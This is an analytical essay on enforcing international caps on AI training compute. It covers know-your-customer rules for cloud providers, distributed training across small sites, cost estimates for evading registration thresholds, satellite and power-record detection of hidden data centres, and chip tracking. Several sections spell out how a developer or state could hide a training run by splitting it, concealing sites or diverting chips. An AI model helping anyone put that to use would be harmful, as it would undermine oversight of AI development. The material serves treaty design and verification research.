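The two researchers argue that disguise doesn't help against this, because training needs a certain amount of computation at a certain rate, and a customer who adds other work to hide it only increases both. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that each provider must still recognise training on its own chips, and that the defence fails if customers can pass training off as something else. Which view is right depends on how many large customers there are. If only a handful of companies use thousands of chips, inspectors can visit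 all of them, but if hundreds do, mostly for inference, inspectors can't decide which to visit by size alone.

The scheme would be much harder to run with a cap of 10^24 FLOP than with the 10^26 threshold that Seferis and Fist use as their example. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run. They also set the suspicious rate of computing so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to reach the threshold. For 10^26 FLOP, that rate is about 2,700 H100s. For 10^24 it is 27 H100s, which cost less than a million dollars, so the scheme would have to cover many more providers and customers and would raise many more false alarms.

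They consider a three-year delay long enough because the rest of the field will have advanced by then. That is reasonable for a reporting threshold, which lets everyone else keep training larger models. Under a cap that most labs obey, honest competitors can't do that, so a forbidden model that takes three years to train may still be well ahead of theirs when it is finished.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a game-theoretic model of compute governance in June 2025 that includes an example of how a training run could be split. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports, a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by dividing it into 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each job would occupy ten H100s for a month, which no provider would find suspicious.

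But the jobs depend on each other. If the developer ran them one after another at that pace, they would take almost five years. To finish in a month, the developer would have to run all 58 jobs at once and have them exchange updates, which is the traffic Seferis and Fist would look for. So the example is strong evidence that a single provider would notice nothing, but weaker evidence that providers would miss the run if they pooled their records. Pooling only works if the records show that all 58 jobs belong to the same customer.

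### Checking who the customer is

Two front companies that look unrelated would have their compute counted separately. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed a remedy for the United States, modelled on the identity checks banks must make. A provider would establish who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim would also have providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at anyone's code.

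Ansari also reports RAND's finding that identity checks have the advantage of not depending on a compute threshold, so splitting a run into small pieces doesn't by itself avoid them. In practice, though, the checks are likely to end up with a size limit. Heim and colleagues would reserve thorough checks for customers who want enough chips to train a leading model, because there are few such customers and the checks are expensive. They suggest borrowing from banks' checks on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client's real owners. That would be too expensive to do for every start-up that rents ten H100s.

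The United States has made several attempts at such rules. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report within fifteen days any training run by a foreign customer that could produce a model with certain capabilities, and to make their foreign resellers report such runs too (ChinaTalk, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*). ChinaTalk thought the companies would need a clearer technical definition of these runs, based on something they could measure before a run began. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress was debating in May 2026, would instead extend export controls to the cloud by counting remote access to chips as an export. Cloud companies would then have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or had a licence, according to the Carnegie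 Endowment (2026).

Rules of this kind govern who may use American chips, so they would do little about an American lab that splits its own run. That is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record large domestic customers as well. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over other providers or countries. Heim and colleagues similarly expect their own scheme to succeed only if many countries adopt it.

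None of these checks apply to chips the developer owns, unless the law treats the owner as a provider. Heim and colleagues propose doing this so that an AI company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. That makes sense for a company with huge, well-known data centres, but it doesn't help regulators find chips in a rented warehouse that nobody has declared.

### How distant sites can train one model

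Splitting a training run across many small sites used to be impractical because the copies of the model had to exchange too much data. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that in ordinary training every copy starts each step with identical parameters, exchanges its corrections with the others and applies the same update. No copy can start the next step until the exchange is finished. For Llama 3.1-405B, one set of corrections is as large as the model itself, about 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit household connection would take 18 hours, so ten thousand steps would take about twenty years.

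In newer methods, the sites synchronize only occasionally. Each site receives a complete copy of the model and its own share of the training text. It trains alone for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its parameters since the last exchange. The sites average their changes, and each continues from the result. Sites that exchange updates a tenth as often send a tenth as much data.

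This works because all the copies start from the same point and learn from similar text, so their changes mostly agree. Researchers worked out the mathematics for small models before 2020, and in 2023 Douillard and colleagues applied it to language models in a method called DiLoCo. Developers can also compress the changes heavily before sending them, because a rough version of an update works almost as well as an exact one.

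The copies drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them can produce a worse model. Rahman compares them to walkers going down two parallel valleys, whose average position may be on top of the hill between them. The problem grows with the number of copies. It is smaller for large models, but each site needs enough memory to hold a complete copy. If the model doesn't fit, several sites have to share one copy and constantly exchange intermediate results, which is what slow connections handle worst.

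Loose coupling also makes a run harder to stop. In an ordinary run, one broken chip can hold up thousands of others. *Agora* cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, or about one every three hours. Some of the newest methods let the remaining sites carry on when one drops out, so inspectors who shut down a single site may not stop the training.

### Runs that have actually happened

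Volunteer groups and start-ups have carried out most of the public experiments. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days a run that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Another project trained a one-billion-parameter model at about 80% of the speed of a central cluster. In 2025 a public run reached 7.5 billion parameters with each copy of the model split across machines, which is harder than giving each machine a full copy. According to the paper, progress in this area may be further along than many researchers realise.

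The runs have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained across the world on a trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with about seven times as many parameters, trained over ordinary internet links with unvetted contributors. Rahman puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which makes it the largest published run using this family of methods. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and compressing the updates more than a hundredfold barely reduced the model's quality. The model matched Llama 2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on substantially more text.

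These results undercut part of the case that structuring is detectable. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if sites could train together with almost no exchange of data. They thought this unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of involved only four sites and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is more than seventy times that size. Their other arguments have held up better. Sites still have to send each other a lot of data, and a cloud provider that meters its customers' traffic might notice it. But a developer with its own sites has no cloud provider, and Rahman thinks monitoring ordinary internet traffic is unlikely to work.

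Covenant-72B is also still far from the leading models. Llama 3.1-405B, from 2024, used about eighty times as much compute. That gap matters little for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because Covenant-72B, the largest public run of this kind, already used about half the cap.

### What a secret split run would cost

Rahman's simulator estimates how cheaply a developer could exceed a given compute threshold while keeping every site below 16 H100-equivalents, the registration line in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Rahman assumes that the sites have 100-megabit connections and that the developer must finish within about two years. The simulator covers only pre-training because Rahman expects the later stages to be easier to split.

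The time limit comes from an argument by Epoch AI. When chips, methods and budgets are improving, a very long run is a mistake, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. The longest run worth starting, in years, is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of computing speed per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods and of spending. At recent rates of 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would cut growth to 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives 740 days. A treaty that succeeds in slowing AI down therefore makes slow cheating more attractive, because the cheat's model takes longer to become obsolete.

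The simulator then makes two deductions. The first is for the losses from splitting, which come from drift between copies, compression and the long gaps between exchanges. Drift causes by far the largest loss in most of the runs, while the long gaps cause a loss of 2–10% and compression about 1%. The second deduction is for the limited memory of each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal. The left-hand column of the table includes only the first deduction, and the right-hand column includes both.

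| Training compute matched | Unregistered sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in ordinary, well-planned training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
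| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could break the draft treaty's cap with $1.6 million of hardware, pass the EU's threshold with $31 million and pass California's with $3.8 billion. That is correct as a statement about legal thresholds. But a developer cares about how good the model is, and by that measure the costs look rather different. The $31 million run produces a model that an ordinary developer could have trained with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. To get one worth more than 10^25, the developer has to go to the $441 million run. (Rahman chose each set-up as the cheapest way to reach the figure on the left, so someone who aimed for quality directly might do somewhat better.)

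At the top of the table, extra spending adds very little equivalent compute. Going from the GPT-5-sized run to 10^26 FLOP costs another $1.5 billion and increases equivalent compute by about a tenth. With up to 16 H100-equivalents each, 4,706 sites would hold the equivalent of roughly 75,000 H100s. On a single site, that many chips could do almost 2 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, about 90 times the split run's equivalent compute.

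Splitting a run among tiny sites mainly threatens low caps. It poses little threat to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, as long as the registration threshold is also low. If larger sites can go unregistered, the losses from splitting are much smaller, so a high cap with a high registration threshold could be as vulnerable as a low cap.

The table's figures are also less reliable for larger runs. Passing 10^24 FLOP takes only about twice the compute of Covenant-72B and requires no new technique. The 10^26 run is about two hundred times larger than any published split run. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. Under more pessimistic assumptions about sharing one model between sites, the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000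 sites would fall by about half. Rahman is confident that split runs can pass the existing thresholds, but much less confident about exact figures beyond 10^26 FLOP.

Some of the assumptions favour the evader. Rahman assumes that it has all the good training text it needs, which at 10^26 FLOP means tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have gathered from the open web. The evader is also assumed to be willing to keep the training secret for two years, though Rahman says a six-month limit wouldn't change the overall conclusion. By simple proportion, the evader would then need at least four times the hardware, or more than $6 million for 10^24 FLOP, which a small company could still afford. These costs exclude buildings, electricity and staff.

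Slower internet connections would raise the cost steeply. At 30 megabits per second the 10^25 run costs $119 million, and at 10 megabits per second it costs $2.8 billion. But Rahman advises against capping connection speeds. Anyone running a site full of expensive chips can easily afford a good connection, and a limit low enough to matter would have to apply to ordinary households, whose connections in the United States average 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads.

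### Registering memory as well as speed

The draft treaty already forbids networking small sites for such a run, but a violation is hard to prove. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that an evader could collect thousands of chips in small, unregistered groups and, if inspectors found one group, deny doing anything forbidden. The drafters chose their limit of 25 gigabits per second because they assumed household connections were impractically slow for training.

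Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed, and MIRI has adopted this change. Every registration threshold so far has measured a cluster by its speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below the threshold and still hold a large model, which avoids much of the loss from splitting. Under the new wording, a cluster must register if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or high-bandwidth memory (1,280 gigabytes). Ordinary research workstations, single AI servers and rendering farms would remain exempt.

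The largest model that fits into an unregistered site falls from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader must then either train a model too small for its compute budget or split each copy between sites and accept the delays. According to Rahman, a 10^25 run becomes about 50% more expensive, and the evader needs roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. At those ratios, the table's figures of $31 million and 34 sites would rise to about $46 million and 170 sites. An earlier estimate in MIRI's post was that the cost would nearly double.

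A cost of $15 million won't stop anyone who is prepared to spend $31 million. The number of sites is a better argument for the change, because each site needs premises, deliveries and technicians, and every extra technician could become a whistleblower. Running 170 sites in secret for two years would be much harder than running 34. MIRI overstates the effect when it says its amendment "closes the distributed training loophole". Rahman's paper says only that evasion becomes expensive and operationally complex.

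The memory limit also wouldn't raise the cost of the 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP runs in Rahman's table, because their cheapest set-ups already stay within 1,280 gigabytes per site. This hardly matters for 10^26, since that run is already so wasteful. But 10^24 is the treaty's cap, and a developer could still exceed it with two sites and $1.6 million. MIRI's post relies on the difficulty of hiding "tens of thousands of nodes", with technicians visiting each of them. Even the largest run in Rahman's table has fewer than five thousand nodes, and a run with only two wouldn't need a large workforce to maintain them.

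At that level, an evader barely needs to split the run. Under the drafters' own optimistic assumptions, a single cluster of 16 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. The registration threshold and the cap therefore leave no margin against a patient evader. The drafters could raise the cap, which would permit more capable models, or lower the threshold. A threshold of eight H100s would double the number of sites the evader needs, to about four, but a university group with two standard eight-chip servers would have to register. If the drafters do neither, the treaty has to depend on knowing where even quite small numbers of chips went.

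## How small a data centre can be and still be found

Any rule that requires owners to register their clusters depends on someone finding the unregistered ones. An undeclared facility is detectable if a verifier who doesn't know it exists would probably find it before it finished a forbidden training run. Working out what a known data centre is doing is a separate task, in which inspectors already know where to look. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on AI research, likewise separates methods for exposing covert projects from those for monitoring declared organisations and chips.

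Size matters most to whether a data centre can be found, because a small one looks much like any other building with air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For the search for hidden facilities, they put this at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW), as much as 8,000 American homes. A verifier can find most sites of that size or larger if nobody is hiding them, but its chances drop sharply for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

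### Cooling equipment seen from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and equipment outside the building has to get rid of it. Satellites can photograph that equipment to find data centres even in a state that refuses all cooperation.

A 10 MW site usually has rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres, the size of a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. At 1 MW, or 1,000 H100-equivalents, designers normally use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. At 100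 kW, the facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its few outdoor cooling units look like those on millions of shops and offices.

Cooling towers are optional, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that air-cooled systems don't need them, and that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors. The owner of a 10 MW site could therefore avoid towers by accepting higher running costs. But a large air-cooled chiller removes only about 1 MW of heat, so the site would need around ten, and an analyst might still notice them on such a small building.

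Analysts also look for a substation with transformers, rows of backup generators and large flat roofs, often pale. A similar building surrounded by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres, but seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires better than 30 centimetres, so smaller sites require sharper images and closer attention. The Federation's study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks.

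For a government, deciding which buildings to visit is harder than paying for the images. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single picture of the whole of China would cost about $140 million at the lowest price, though sharp images can cost many times more. Repeated images help with that choice, because construction takes months or years and an analyst can watch a site grow. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the Federation found that companies' announcements didn't match what the images showed.

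An owner who moves chillers indoors still has to release the heat outside. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such images can help check whether a large suspected site is running, but Rockdale is one of the biggest data centres in the United States, and SatVu already knew where it was. At the same resolution, a 12-metre container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide. An analyst also couldn't tell from the heat alone whether the site was a bitcoin mine or an AI cluster.

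### One small test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW figure comes largely from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that it fails on small sites in general, since a program that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. A perfect score on real data centres also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag. If it flagged one in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false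 alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their number rests on this single study. They think the study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't set a lower limit, because more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. Their comparison of cooling equipment independently suggests that detection gets harder somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW, though it is weaker evidence for any exact threshold.

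The conversion from megawatts to chips is also approximate. An H100 draws slightly more than a kilowatt, counting its share of the server, and newer chips do more computing per watt. A 10 MW building therefore holds more H100-equivalents with each new generation of chips, but looks the same from above.

### Electricity records

A power company might spot the same site from its meter readings, because data centres draw a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The company would certainly notice a new 10 MW customer, but it wouldn't know that the customer was training AI. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospital campuses also run around the clock, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, which have an average capacity of 75 MW.

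The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An international inspectorate could conceivably visit every site in the first group but would struggle with the second. The second group also includes only buildings already labelled as data centres. A hidden 0.1 MW site would be one of millions of ordinary electricity customers in the United States alone.

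A foreign verifier can see these records only if the government cooperates. An owner can also avoid the grid by generating power on site. At a large facility, the gas turbines and their exhaust stacks would be visible from above, but a 1 MW site could run on one or two diesel generators, which many hospitals also have.

Images and power records are only partly independent. A paper mill or a hospital campus with a lot of cooling equipment also has a high, constant load, so both tests would flag many innocent sites. This weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that, because the two are independent, using both shortens the list of suspects more than either does alone. The combination works best against a plain-looking building that uses far too much electricity.

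### Permits, company documents and Epoch AI's census

Large data centres need planning permission, environmental permits, contractors and investors, all of which leave documents behind. Epoch AI combines these documents with satellite images in a public census of frontier data centres. TechSpot describes how the entry for Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio links images to construction data and permits, and puts the construction cost at $18 billion.

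In November 2025, the date of the latest overall figure available, the census covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten also put the share at 15%, or about 3 million of 20.2 million chips. The other 85% isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI set out to map only the largest and most visible sites, and outsiders can name the owners of most of the remaining chips even without knowing which buildings house them. The census shows how much a small team can find with public sources, and a government could probably find far more.

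Finding a data centre also depends on its owner not trying to hide it. Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site partly because the turbines looked connected and partly from earlier tweets by Elon Musk. Even in the United States, state and local laws differ in how much construction information they make public.

Documents can nevertheless reveal sites that a satellite search might miss. Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in China's Xinjiang and Qinghai regions that would together use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which American export rules barred from China. The average site would have just under 3,000 chips and draw three to four megawatts, well below the size at which Clymer's program succeeded. The Decoder reports that one company, Nyocor, planned to install about 2,000 chips in its first phase.

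Bloomberg also interviewed more than a dozen people who had been involved in US government investigations of chip smuggling or knew about them. None of those familiar with the investigations had known about the building work in Xinjiang, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. This is some evidence that intelligence agencies don't know about every such project, although the people best placed to know may not talk to reporters. Nvidia replied that a web page asking for restricted products isn't the same as a working data centre. The planners also wanted approval and business, so they had more reason to publish their plans than a secret weapons-style programme would.

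### People who know

Smaller data centres are harder to detect from their buildings and power lines, but the chance that someone reports one depends on how many people know about it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note that both have strong precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblower programmes could be effective even if a developer split its work over fairly small clusters, which are hard to find by searching for data centres.

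*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the project and the number of people who know about it. If each insider independently had a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance of a leak within two years would be 18% with ten insiders and 87% with a hundred. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would probably be lower in a state programme, but the calculation shows why an evader would want a small team.

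A small site is also safer for the evader because it needs few technicians. But a competitive model still needs scarce specialists, whether it trains in one large hall or in ten containers, and colleagues may notice when several of them stop publishing or change jobs without explanation. For this reason, two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor the employment of AI researchers.

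Technical collection may also become less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make such collection cheap but will also flood the information environment with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important. They would be especially useful to a verifier choosing which of several thousand ordinary-looking buildings to inspect.

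### When the owner is hiding the site

All the size limits so far assume the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. A determined state could build it underground, give it its own power supply, or put it inside an industrial site that already needs cooling and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents for such cases comes from reasoning about how each signal could fail, and they say it is very uncertain.

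Two other intelligence methods are of limited help. Intercepting network traffic reveals little about a training run on a single site, because the site exchanges little data with the outside and its owner can disconnect the training network entirely. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even underground. But the sensors have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country, and an owner could defeat them by damping the machinery.

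Undeclared chips could also be hidden in a room of a declared data centre, where their power use and cooling would not look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors would also need the right to inspect suspicious undeclared sites, because an image or a tip rarely proves a violation by itself.

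### Comparing the detection limit with the cap

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 chips is good enough depends on the cap. The table shows how long a single undeclared site running at 40% utilisation would take to reach each proposed cap and the 10^26 FLOP threshold used in American rules.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
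| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

A two-year training run of 10^27 FLOP needs 40,000 H100s, which draw 40 MW or more, so a verifier has a good chance of finding the site if nobody hides it. A run of 10^26 FLOP over the same period needs 4,000 H100s, which draw between 3.2 and 10 MW. Clymer's sample had no data centres in that range, so we can't say with much confidence whether satellites would find one.

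These methods can't detect violations of the two lower caps. The 400 H100s needed for 10^25 FLOP can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket, and the 40 needed for 10^24 would fit easily in a single container. Searching for buildings therefore works fairly well for enforcing the caps that Miotti and Aguirre propose, but does almost nothing to enforce the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If a state can hide 100,000 H100s, it could break even a cap of 10^27 FLOP within ten months.

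A small data centre can also escape detection by finishing its training run before a verifier finds it. Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance each year of finding a site with 10,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then finish before discovery 58% of the time, and a run of 10^24 FLOP more than 99% of the time. If the cap is low, the verifier's best opportunity is therefore before the chips are switched on, while the owner is buying equipment, hiring people and preparing the building.

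### How large a covert national project could be

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, has estimated how much AI compute a national programme could divert. The estimate is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 policy scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project.

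The scenario's world has far more chips than today's. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives 0.001% of the world's compute in the scenario as about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 280 million. The range is then 280,000 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. If the chips worked as one cluster, the low end would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three and a half months, and the median in under three weeks.

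A state that diverted the chips would also have to power and hide them. The 1.5 million chips would draw at least 1.5 gigawatts if they were H100s. That is 50% more than Hyperion, a data centre planned by Meta that the Federation of American Scientists compares in area with Manhattan. Newer chips would need less power, but a state that wanted to keep every site below 10 megawatts might still need around a hundred sites. It would have to staff them all in secret and accept the losses from splitting the training between them. A covert project of that size could probably obtain more compute than it could use without being detected.

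In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first, and within a year the declarations cover everyone with more than about 2,800. Hamamoto reports that about 1% of the compute sold can't be traced to a final location. Satellite images later reveal half of it, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. These are assumptions in a story, and satellites could plausibly find half of the missing compute only if much of it sits in large buildings. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

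In their podcast summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This depends on the open projects continuing to grow, as they do in Plan A. Under a strict cap, they would have to stop at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and a hidden project with 1% of the world's chips could overtake all of them. An amount of hidden compute that Plan A can tolerate could therefore defeat a cap.

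There appears to be no public estimate of how soon intelligence agencies would notice such a project. Koopmanschap and Barten say only that public information gives a poor idea of what agencies can achieve by combining their methods. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on agencies to detect secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and because many small sites can increasingly train a single model together. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden sites would only need to cover chips made before the agreement began.

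## Keeping track of the chips

Tracing chips from the factory to the buyer gives a verifier a second way to find small, hidden data centres that satellites and power records miss. Forty H100s fit in an ordinary-looking container, but they came from one of very few factories, and somebody sold and delivered them.

This helps more with new chips, which a verifier can follow from the factory onwards. For chips sold before an agreement, it has to rely on old sales records and owners' declarations. Rahman finds that the best hardware for a secret split run is often an older chip, the A100, the H100's predecessor, which is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed. Rahman estimates that the cheapest way to match Llama 3.1-405B's training compute uses about 31,000 A100s.

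### From the factory to the scrapyard

Advanced AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and no other company comes close to the scale at which it packages processors with their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at these plants could count nearly every new AI chip. Each model of chip uses a known number of memory units, so inspectors could also check the processor and memory counts against each other.

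Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors track each new chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. The researchers think this would be enough today, whatever the cap, although stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the number needed to exceed the cap falls. They don't think anyone could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips. If that became possible, the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

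Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and the political requirements are demanding. China is building its own chip industry, so a treaty would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of how far behind China is. In one, it is generations behind in lithography, while in another, its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Counting chips at the factory will become harder if chipmaking spreads to more countries.

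A registry would keep the chip count up to date. Ansari describes a system that gives each chip a unique identifier and tracks it from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. To be useful for a cap, the registry would need to record each chip's type, owner and facility, and every sale, move and repair. It would also need proof of destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrapped and sell them.

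*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can exploit each sale. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it is sold.

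The identifier also has to be hard to copy. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes an American smuggling case in which surveillance footage allegedly shows two men using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and putting them on dummy servers to fool inspectors. An inspector who read only the labels would have thought that no servers were missing. The H100 has a better form of identification, because Nvidia builds secret keys into the chip that can be used to prove it is genuine. Ansari rates chip registries as a near-term measure that needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

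### How many chips are unaccounted for

The best public inventory is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite its total as 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

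Ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of total compute at the end of 2025, the latest date in the data. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this compute too, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

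A million H100-equivalents running together for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is three times the highest proposed cap and nearly fifty times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 for all its research and users.

Nobody could easily gather these chips in secret, however. A million H100s would draw more than a gigawatt on one site, and splitting them into groups of 16 would require 62,500 sites. Most of the untraced chips probably aren't hidden. Epoch AI's "Other" category is what remains after it has allocated chips to the major owners, so it includes smaller companies that have never concealed anything. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the supplier records the sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on. Under a treaty, many owners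 of untraced chips would presumably declare them.

Chips can also be traced without being monitored. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, but not which building they are in or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

The million also overstates what a verifier can tolerate, because most violations need far fewer chips. An inventory of the existing stock that was 99.9% complete would still miss about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Just 40 H100s, about two millionths of the stock, could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within two years. Probably no inventory of chips already sold could be accurate enough to rule that out.

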